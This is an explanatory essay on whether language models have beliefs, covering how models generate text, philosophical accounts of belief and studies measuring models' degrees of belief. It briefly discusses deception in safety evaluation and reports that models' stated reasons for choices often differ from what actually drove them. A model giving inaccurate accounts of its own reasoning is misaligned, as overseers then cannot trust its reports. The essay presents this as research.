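# Whether language models have beliefs or opinions, and whether their errors can be delusions

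## What a language model is and what the question asks

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The term now also covers the chat systems that companies build around such networks, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many users say that these systems think, believe things, have opinions or are deluded, and many other people answer that a text generator can do none of this. People disputed what machines could do with language long before language models existed. Descartes held that no machine could arrange its words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) observes that language models appear to challenge his claim.

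The question also has practical consequences for safety evaluation. Deceiving a person means, roughly, getting them to believe something one does not believe oneself. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that a safety evaluator who reports that a model deceived its user therefore presumes that the model has beliefs. If models have no beliefs, the evaluator needs another definition of deception.

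### How a model produces an answer

In the strict sense that Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives the term, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in that vocabulary the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

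the probability that it comes next, given everything before it. After "The capital of Spain is", a model might put 0.97 on "Madrid", a little on "located" and next to nothing on "banana" (the figures are only for illustration).

The model itself only computes a probability distribution over the next token. Surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Unless the software always picks the most likely token, two runs on the same question can produce different answers.

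The function's computation depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the network over text, often trillions of words, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce its prediction errors. These changes produce whatever in the weights makes "Madrid" likely as the capital of Spain, without anyone entering that fact. The resulting base model continues texts plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Spain?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Portugal?", because quiz sheets list one question after another.

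Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually train the network further on chosen examples, then reward outputs that fit human preferences and, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, outputs that are correct.

Chat adds a second loop around the first, in which the software adds each user message to the transcript and feeds the whole transcript to the model again. The weights stay fixed throughout, and all conversations share them, so anything carried over from one turn to the next has to be in the text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how developers at the time got a model to converse by putting a hidden preface before the user's question. The preface announced a dialogue between a human and a clever AI agent and gave two sample questions with their answers.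 Post-training now teaches the model the format of a conversation, but the model still continues a transcript in which one of the speakers is an assistant.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The same loop generates this text, which then becomes input for everything after it, so a long calculation can build on intermediate results. The safety report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without written reasoning answered "sugar cube". A system with written reasoning wrote about pencils, coffee beans and candles before settling on the coffee bean.

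A finished product contains more than a model. GPT-5, a model from 2025, processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, also have memory, a browser or control of a computer. Shanahan puts such systems in order: the model alone, the text-only chatbot, models that take images, systems that fetch web pages or run programs, and finally robots with cameras. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like checking whether a nearby pot is full of water and reporting back, which a text-only chatbot cannot do. In his view, the word needs fewer caveats with each step towards the robots. Many systems in use today fall in the middle of this order, so an argument about text-only models from the early 2020s may not apply to them.

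A language model's training to predict tokens does not settle whether it has beliefs. Some people infer that it has none because it only predicts tokens, and Shanahan's 2022 paper contains a similar statement about the bare model. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which tunes the network for goals other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, yet they also see and remember. Shanahan has since rejected the reductionist reading of his paper, explaining that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate and that his "really" and "just" carried no metaphysical weight. Training on human writing also favours output that resembles what believers write, so that resemblance alone is weak evidence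 that a model has beliefs.

### Four claims about one sentence

Take a model that answers a question about Spain with the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain". People easily run together four claims about this event:

- The output is a meaningful sentence, and it means that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- The system carries the information that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- The system believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
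- The system asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Containing information, believing it and asserting it do not always occur together. A road atlas contains information but has no beliefs. A person may believe something for a lifetime without ever saying so, and a liar asserts what he does not believe.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) disputes even the claim that a language model's words have meaning. It starts with ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window", where only the speaker's intention settles whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. It then argues that every expression needs intentions behind it to have a meaning, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. Models, it claims, have no such intentions. If this is right, nothing settles whether "Madrid"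 in a model's output refers to the Spanish city or the small town in Iowa.

One reply, which Millière and Buckner trace to Kripke and Putnam, is that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to an original naming, and that a model's output may inherit this chain from human text. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, instead compares the output to maps and inscriptions, which have no intentions but still have content that people can check and act on. The comparison is not decisive, since somebody with intentions drew the map. But the argument against meaning also depends on the dispute about belief, because it assumes that models lack the relevant attitudes. Anyone who concludes that models have beliefs and intentions has a reason to reject it. In any case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs.

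The claim about information is the least contentious of the four. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". She may casually remark that both of them knew it. But if she had found the answer on Wikipedia, she would not think that Wikipedia literally knew it, and Shanahan thinks the same of the bare model. A network can also carry information without using it. A researcher might be able to read the capital of Spain off a network's internal activity even though that activity played no part in producing the word "Madrid".

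Views on whether language models have beliefs range from thinking it confused to attribute beliefs to them at all to taking the attribution at face value. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a simple chatbot did not have beliefs because it had no way of checking its words against the world. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits models with "quasi-beliefs", states that their behaviour supports treating as beliefs, whether or not they are real beliefs.

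To assert a sentence, a speaker must put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. Leighton considers a case similar to the Madrid one, in which a model outputs "The capital of France is Paris". He allows that the model takes part in linguistic practice, since its output licenses the inference that Paris is in France and changes under correction. But he denies that the model takes ownership of its output in the way a speaker does when they treat a claim as a commitment and can be held to account for it. Sometimes the responsibility may lie with a person. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss proxy assertions, which AI systems generate on behalf of people; when an airline's chatbot states the refund rules, it is natural to hold that the airline has asserted them.

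### What sort of attitude belief is

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. This sense is broader and more mundane than the everyday one, in which "I believe so" suggests doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) includes the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of their beliefs.

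Belief is a propositional attitude, a state of the form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a sentence that expresses a proposition. A proposition is what sentences with the same meaning have in common. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid es la capital de España" express the same proposition, which a person can believe, doubt, hope for or fear.

Desire differs from belief in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and is mistaken if it doesn't. A desire that doesn't match the world is not a mistake. For example, someone who wants Barcelona to be the capital of Spain would like the world to change to fit that desire.

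Supposition and pretence are harder to tell from belief, because they can produce the same words. Someone who supposes that Barcelona is the capital of Spain assumes it temporarily, reasons from it and then drops it. An actor playing a Spanish minister speaks, during the play, as though it were true. The difficulty is acute with language models, because they use the same operation to complete prompts about fact and fiction. Shanahan's examples include a prompt about the first person to walk on the Moon, which a model completes with "Neil Armstrong", and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, which it completes with "the Shire".

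We could tell the attitudes apart by looking at how the system responds in the rest of the conversation. After a story in which Barcelona is the capital of Spain, a system that believes the capital is Madrid should go back to saying Madrid when a user asks where to send a letter to the Spanish government. Philosophers disagree about whether belief is just such a pattern of responses or whether the pattern is only a sign of an internal state.

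Nor can anyone read a belief directly from the model's probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defines a credence as a degree of confidence in a proposition, whereas the model's 0.97 is the probability of a token after a particular string. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Spain's capital is Madrid" will therefore generally have different probabilities although they express the same proposition, and in the middle of a recipe both will have a probability near zero. Keeling and Street nevertheless hold that scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They think it at least plausible that models have credences, but they find the present evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual techniques for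 measuring credences may not give accurate results.

Whether models have beliefs is a different question from whether they are conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be one. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Some philosophers argue that only a conscious being can have beliefs, but this needs an argument because it does not follow from the definition of belief. Whether models have moral standing is also a separate question. A newborn baby matters morally long before anyone would say it has beliefs about capital cities, and a system might have many such beliefs even if nothing can go well or badly for it.

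### Two premises, and a puzzle about delusion

Much of the case against belief in language models rests on two premises, one of which is that models lack sensory experience. Goldstein and Levinstein, who set out to refute this objection, state it as a question: how could a system understand prompts about the external world if its only inputs are strings of text, without perceptual experience or feedback from movement? "Experience" could mean input from sensors, in which case the premise is false of a system that takes pictures from a camera. It could also mean felt experience, which a camera does not obviously provide, and then the premise is a claim about consciousness.

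The other premise is that models lack stable commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems give inconsistent outputs even for identical or similar inputs, and according to Millière and Buckner, such instability across prompts counts against stable, belief-like states. But commitment is different from stability. Someone who often changes his mind can still take responsibility for what he said yesterday, and a good thermometer gives consistent readings without being committed to them. How stable a model is also depends on what counts as the believer: the weights that all conversations share, the instance running in one conversation, or the character that speaks in it.

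Even if models lack sensory experience or stable commitments, a further argument is needed to show that belief requires either one.

Delusion adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose a model outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" and goes on doing so after its user has quoted an atlas at it. The user calls the model deluded. Asked whether it believes anything, the same user says of course not, it is a piece of software. Psychiatry ordinarily treats a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence, and on that understanding the user is in trouble:

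- The model has no beliefs.
- The model is deluded about the capital of Spain.
- Whoever is deluded about something has a belief about it.

These claims cannot all be true. The user can stop denying that language models have beliefs, or can call the output false rather than delusional. A bolder option is to deny that delusions have to be beliefs, as some philosophers of psychiatry do.

Or the user can say that "deluded" means something different when people apply it to software. "Hallucination" is a precedent. In medicine it means perceiving what is not there, but the safety report uses it for false statements in a model's text, without suggesting that the model perceived anything. The user would then have to say what "deluded" means in its new sense, and could no longer draw the inferences that the clinical sense allows, including that the model believes Barcelona is the capital.

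## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Whether that user can keep calling the model deluded depends on what it takes to have a belief. According to one family of accounts, it takes only the right pattern of actions and reactions. Looking inside the system is useful only for finding out what it would do next. If such an account is correct, anyone who can question a language model at length can investigate whether it believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

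### Dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, proposes that to believe something is just to have a suitable cluster of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve when put in water. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge has behavioural dispositions, such as to say so if asked, to open the fridge when he wants a beer and to offer one to a thirsty guest. He also has phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there, and cognitive dispositions, such as to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype.

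On this account, someone believes that P if he matches the stereotype for believing that P closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and each holds only if all else is equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may tell a guest that he has none. He still believes that there is beer in the fridge, because he will behave like a believer again as soon as the guest leaves. But if Joe denies having beer when he understands the question and isn't trying to mislead anyone, we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise it is there.

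A model that believes Madrid is the capital of Spain should therefore do more than complete one sentence correctly. It should give the same answer in Spanish, mark "Barcelona" wrong on a pupil's quiz and suggest Madrid to someone who wants to visit the Spanish parliament. If a user asks it to play a character who thinks the capital is Barcelona, its answers in character don't count against the belief, for the same reason that Joe's fib doesn't. Switching to Barcelona merely because the user sounded doubtful is harder to excuse. The model has the phenomenal dispositions only if it has conscious experiences.

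Schwitzgebel (2025) later named the general idea in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism about belief is the view that facts near the surface fully determine what a system believes. In his version, the surface includes behaviour, conscious experience and the passing cognitive states that link them, while neurons and low-level architecture lie beneath it. He compares belief to extraversion, which consists in being outgoing, whatever kind of brain makes a person that way.

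Schwitzgebel supports this with an imagined alien whose inner workings differ from ours as much as possible. The alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, without first asking about its anatomy. He also points to why people care about beliefs. You want to know what your friend thinks of dungarees so you can tell which birthday present would please her and what she is quietly thinking about your new boyfriend's clothes.

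One objection is that beliefs cause behaviour, and a pattern in behaviour could not cause that behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" does not always introduce a hidden cause. For example, we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. We therefore cannot infer that beliefs are hidden causes just because we say that people act "because" of them, but this gives no reason to think that there is no stored state behind the pattern.

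Since he gives experience a place in belief and expects no agreement about whether machines have any, Schwitzgebel introduces a second notion for them, belief with an asterisk. Belief\* needs only the behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive ones that reduce to networks of behavioural ones. His conditions for a language model, applied to the Madrid sentence, come to roughly this:

- Asked for the capital of Spain, the model consistently outputs "Madrid" or something equivalent.
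- It frequently does the same when the capital bears on some other text that it is producing, such as a travel plan.
- It rarely outputs a denial, a profession of ignorance, or the denial of a plain consequence, for example that the capital of Spain is not on the coast.
- When the fact, combined with others that the model believes\*, has a consequence that matters to its answer, the model commonly outputs the consequence or enters a state that makes it easier to output later.
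- All of this stays fairly stable unless evidence to the contrary turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models generally failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron and gave it atomic number 27, then later in the same answer gave that number to cobalt and concluded that the element was cobalt. But he found excellent stability on widely shared facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Those models are old now, so their errors are weak evidence about later ones. His method of judging each fact separately still applies, and it allows that a model can believe\* a similar fact, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, while having no belief\* about which breakfast is better.

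### Interpretation

Curry, who defends interpretationism, argues that dispositionalists have no principled way of their own to tell which dispositions belong to the belief about Madrid and which belong to some other belief. On this argument, they must either look inside the believer after all or adopt the interpretationist's answer, that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it.

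Interpretationism owes much to Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His usual example was a chess computer. An opponent can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see that its queen is in danger, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. In practice, this works better than predicting the move from the computer's program (the design stance) or from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance).

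The physical stance also works on a language model in principle, since someone could carry out every multiplication by hand. After an absurd amount of work, they would have the exact probability of "Madrid" after one particular string, and they would have to start again for the next string. From the design stance, they would expect the model to continue a text in the way that its training favours. But to predict how it would address a letter to the Spanish government, they would probably ask themselves what a knowledgeable assistant would write, and so would already be ascribing beliefs to somebody, if only to a character. From the intentional stance, they would predict directly that the system will put Madrid on the envelope, because it believes that Madrid is the capital and is trying to help.

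Goldstein and Lederman state the condition exactly in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), and Smolin and Wilder quote it. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this account, being predictable in this way is sufficient for having beliefs, whatever the system is made of. It is also necessary, so a system with a perfect copy of human circuitry would have no beliefs if nobody could predict its actions this way.

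This condition attributes beliefs and desires together, so a single answer is weak evidence. The answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain" fits a model that believes this and wants to inform as well as it fits a model that believes the capital is Barcelona and wants to mislead. To separate the two hypotheses, an interpreter needs situations in which they predict different things, such as a request for a deliberately false answer. A model that believes the capital is Madrid and goes along with the request should name almost any city except Madrid. The condition doesn't specify how good a prediction has to be, and Goldstein and Lederman's word "sufficiently" leaves room for borderline cases.

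In his essays on radical interpretation, the task of making sense of a speaker from scratch, Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter can identify one belief only against the background of many others, most of which the interpreter must consider true and coherent. Nobody can believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain while being wrong about what a capital is, what Spain is and whether Madrid is a city, because nothing would then make the belief one about Madrid. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he added that a believer must have the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be mistaken. In his example, a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, in Davidson's sense, only if he recognises that his earlier belief was false.

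Davidson concluded that creatures without language, including dogs and infants, have no beliefs, which many philosophers find hard to accept. His conditions for belief are more favourable to language models. A current chat system can say a great deal about Spain, most of it true, and can explain what it means to be wrong about a capital. If a user shows it an earlier answer that named Barcelona as the capital, it can identify the mistake and correct what depended on it. A sceptic will answer that a model can use the word "mistake" correctly without grasping that it has made one. It would be evidence for the sceptic if the model apologised for "Madrid" as readily as for "Barcelona" whenever a user complained, because it would then be responding to the complaint rather than the error.

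### Quasi-belief, or the whole hog

Chalmers offers a way to apply interpretationism to language models without assuming it is the correct account of belief. He says that a system quasi-believes that P if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes that P. Interpretationists define belief in the same words, but Chalmers only stipulates the meaning of a new term. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would help its user most, and quasi-desires to help as much as it can, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

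A quasi-belief need not fall short of belief, and Chalmers's definition applies to humans too. An opponent could still argue that a model lacks even quasi-beliefs because its behaviour is too erratic to interpret. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough to make interpretation possible, though a model will have no quasi-beliefs in the areas where it is inconsistent. By this standard, a model can have a quasi-belief about Madrid while ChatGPT 4.5 has none about waffles, a distinction much like the one Schwitzgebel marked with his asterisk.

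In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the ordinary sense of those words. They begin with observations that any user can make, such as that ChatGPT understood a question about the capital of France. They then rely on connections between mental states. Something that understands a question and answers it does so on the basis of what it takes to be true, and with some aim. On their view, anyone who accepts the observation therefore has to accept that ChatGPT has other mental states too. Cappelen and Dever deny that this argument presupposes any general theory of mind, such as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

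Cappelen and Dever spend much of their book rebutting bad reasons for refusing the first step. One is the inference from "ChatGPT predicts text" to "ChatGPT *just* predicts text", which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever also consider an improved version, which adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that if "everything the system does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that it understands them, and if it excludes understanding, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

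They call the other bad reason the performance-existence fallacy: inferring from bad performance that there is no mind. Children burst into tears over what an imaginary friend told them, make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago.

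That seems right about minds as a whole, but it is a weaker defence of particular beliefs, at least if interpretationism is correct. A child who is asked to name the capital of Spain on three successive days and answers "Madrid", "Barcelona" and "Lisbon", with no new information in between, has a mind, but he doesn't believe that Madrid is the capital.

The more serious objection is to the first step. A sceptic will say that he never observed ChatGPT *understanding* anything, only text that would indicate understanding if a person had written it. Cappelen and Dever reply that the same objection would apply to other people, since we see only their outward behaviour too, yet we usually don't hesitate to say that they understood us. The reply has some force, but we know much more about other people than a single exchange shows, including that they are built and raised as we are. We have less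 evidence about a language model, so we need to check how far the pattern in its behaviour extends before relying on it.

Goldstein and Levinstein examined how models behave in games. They found the behaviour suggestive of the kind of planning that beliefs and desires support, but concluded that the data were not decisive.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A more systematic test came in September 2026. Smolin and Wilder reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about an unknown fact, the same degree of belief should affect all of its answers that depend on that fact. An observer should be able to infer it from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

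Smolin and Wilder used unknowns with two possible values from three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or hypertension and a body mass index of 24.4, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them is a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. In the third, the model read the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions produced the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and for every case they gave each of nine models the same 16 prompts.

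Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number between 0 and 1, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for decisions. One asked only for the decision itself, such as whether to screen the patient. Four set a threshold ("screen if the probability is at least 10%"), four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder matched the last twelve to each other. An agent who cares only about the expected result should take a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 whenever the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), so a bet at 2 to 1 is equivalent to a threshold of one third.

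They then supposed that for each case there is a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model says yes to decision *j* depends on *z* through

logit P(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case. Requiring β*ⱼ* to be positive means that a higher degree of belief can only make a yes more likely. Restrictions like this give the test its bite, because a sufficiently flexible formula could squeeze any behaviour whatever into one number per case. Smolin and Wilder estimated the α's and β's on some cases and turned to fresh ones. There they inferred *z* from the three probability reports alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse.

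The predictions were good for highly capable models. Smolin and Wilder measured them partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model gave them different answers under the same prompt. Guessing would score 0.5, and highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also accounted for between 60% and 90% of the variation in these models' answers (R²). They were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions still tended to rise with *z* but with a lot of noise. Scores rose broadly in line with a general index of model capability.

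Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the formula generalises. They fitted it to two of the domains and two of the ways of presenting a decision, then applied it without further adjustment to the remaining domain and the remaining way. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but became much less accurate for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions, which is what we would expect if the answers depend on a single degree of belief.

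Smolin and Wilder kept only cases where all 16 answers came in a readable format. This had little effect on most models, but Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker ones, lost 37% of its Werewolf cases. If the model was also more confused in those cases, its score is too high.

A model can also be asked directly how probable it thinks something is, though Keeling and Street had warned that the usual techniques for measuring a model's credences may be inaccurate. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions of a model's decisions based only on its stated probability with predictions based on all its other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance, but for weak models it was a considerably worse summary. A capable model's stated probability is therefore good evidence of how it will decide, at least on one-off questions like these.

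### The refused bet

Suppose that a model states a probability of 0.60 that a patient has kidney disease, and then declines a bet that wins 2 points if he does and loses 1 if he doesn't. The expected value of the bet is

0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.80.

Declining earns no points, so the refusal needs explaining. Perhaps the model has no degree of belief in the event, and "0.60" was just a plausible thing to write. Or perhaps it has one, but the number it wrote doesn't express it; a degree below one third would justify the refusal. Or perhaps it believes the event to degree 0.60 but dislikes losing, as many people do. It would then refuse only if it weighed a lost point more than three times as heavily as a point won, since three times the expected loss of 0.40 equals the expected gain of 1.20.

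Deciding between these explanations takes many refusals, because an interpreter can always reconcile a single refusal with a belief by adjusting a desire. A model that weighs losses four times as heavily as gains should take a bet at 2 to 1 only if the probability of winning is at least 0.67. The threshold falls to 0.50 at 4 to 1 and about 0.31 at 9 to 1. If the model's choices fit these thresholds, aversion to losses explains them well. If they fit no consistent set of thresholds, attributing a belief to the model explains little about them.

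Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet than when the same decision was presented as a threshold. In the strongest models, such differences largely disappeared. Smolin and Wilder decline to call the difference irrational, since it might reflect risk aversion. They suggest that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, because their answers vary together from case to case, but that these degrees are on a different scale from the probabilities the models state.

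Their remaining experiment examined where the stated probability comes from. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason in words about a case without giving a probability, and collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with the reasoning text, so the weights alone do not fix the degree of belief. Answers that followed a different piece of reasoning still helped to predict a model's decisions, though usually less well than answers that followed the same one. Two conversations with the same model can evidently arrive at different degrees of belief about the same case, which makes it hard to say what "the model" believes.

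### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model's behaviour might reveal how likely it takes something to be, and also why it made a particular choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared two sources of evidence about why a model chooses as it does, namely its choices and its own account of them.

They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes at a low, medium or high level, and neither option was better on everything. For the drugs the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Along with its choice, the model named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a simple formula to each model's choices on one set of problems,

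logit P(choose A) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄,

in which each *d* is the difference between the options on one attribute and each β is the weight that the model's choices give to that attribute. On new problems the formula predicts a choice, and it also picks out the attribute that contributed most to the prediction.

The formula matched 80.4% of choices on new problems, ranging from about 65% to 89% across particular models and topics. A version that gave every attribute the same weight did 11% worse, so the models were not just counting advantages. But the attribute a model named as most important was the same as the one picked out by the formula only 61.0% of the time.

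Part of the gap comes from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. The model and the formula disagreed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated. Models also did not name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models named symmetry in about 0.3% of cases. When the model and the formula disagreed, the formula more often identified the attribute that was influencing the choice. Freedman and Toni tested this by taking 314 disagreements and deleting one attribute from the description of both options. Deleting the attribute that the formula had picked changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named.

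Freedman and Toni describe what they found as a weak form of "superficial belief". The models act on fairly steady local priorities, such as that efficacy matters more than durability, but have limited ability to report them. Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability sums up its decisions very well. The results may differ partly because Freedman and Toni used small models, such as GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The questions were also different, since stating a probability requires a judgement about the patient, whereas naming the decisive attribute requires a model to explain its own choice. People are also much better at the first task. In a well-known experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the one furthest to the right, but credited the quality of the fabric. We don't usually infer that they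 had no beliefs about stockings. For an interpretationist, then, the 61% is mainly evidence against trusting a model's account of its own reasons.

### Whether behaviour is too cheap a test

Many people object that this reasoning would attribute beliefs to far too many things. A thermostat turns up the heating as though it wanted the room warmer and believed it was cold. According to *Agents and Philosophy*, an introductory text on language model agents, the intentional stance lets us describe a thermostat as wanting a certain temperature and a language model as believing that Paris is the capital of France. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes the same objection to quasi-belief using ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out key words in what users typed and turned them into questions. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person typing.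 Congdon feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model is not one of degree, and thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or merely quasi-beliefs.

ELIZA is easy to exclude. Given Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts about a kidney patient, it will return stock phrases from which nobody could infer a degree of belief about anything. It responds the same way whether it is told that the capital of Spain is Madrid or Barcelona. An interpreter can attribute at most one quasi-desire to it, and ELIZA's list of rules better predicts everything that this quasi-desire predicts.

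The thermostat is a little harder. "It believes that the room is cold" predicts its behaviour perfectly, but "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts it just as well, is no longer, and claims less. An interpretationist can require that talk of beliefs gain us something over the design stance. It gains us nothing with a thermostat but a great deal with a chess computer or a language model, because nobody can in practice predict their behaviour from the program. Dennett himself was relaxed about thermostats and saw no sharp line between them and us, which others regard as a reason to reject his view. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that viable theories that tie belief only to behaviour, or to interpretation, imply that agents built on language models have beliefs, and accepts that many of them imply the same of simpler systems that produce no language. Anyone who finds that intolerable can add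 a condition, as Schwitzgebel does with conscious experience, but has to defend it separately.

A spreadsheet is a harder case for Smolin and Wilder's test. One could be built to compute a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history, report that risk and apply thirteen decision rules to it. An observer could predict its decisions from the reported risk almost without error, and its bets would never be inconsistent. By this measure, the spreadsheet has a stronger claim to having beliefs than GPT-5.6. One could reply that the spreadsheet does only one task, whereas GPT-5.6 also plays Werewolf, forecasts experiments and answers questions about where to post a letter to the Spanish government. Accepting this reply, which is a good one, means accepting that coherence within a single task is weak evidence of belief. The phrase "sufficiently well" also doesn't specify how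 many tasks a system would have to cover.

Ned Block's objection in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) is meant to hold however broad the required behaviour is. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can talk about Spain, bets and its own mistakes as well as any person can, but all it does is look things up, and Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, two systems can behave identically in conversation although only one of them thinks, so no test of behaviour is sufficient to show that a system thinks.

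Some superficialists accept the consequence. Schwitzgebel notes that, on a purely behavioural view, even an entity made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react like someone who believes it, though such an entity is presumably physically impossible. On his own view, a lookup machine with no conscious experience would at best be a borderline believer.

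Another reply is that the machine could never exist. Suppose that at each point in a conversation there were only ten sensible next words. A conversation of 1,000 words could then go in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers, so it cannot be looking up the whole conversation when it responds to a prompt that nobody has written before. But this reply doesn't successfully defend the claim that behaviour is all there is to belief. If the reply is right, good enough behaviour in our universe is evidence of something better than a lookup table inside, which suggests that what is inside matters.

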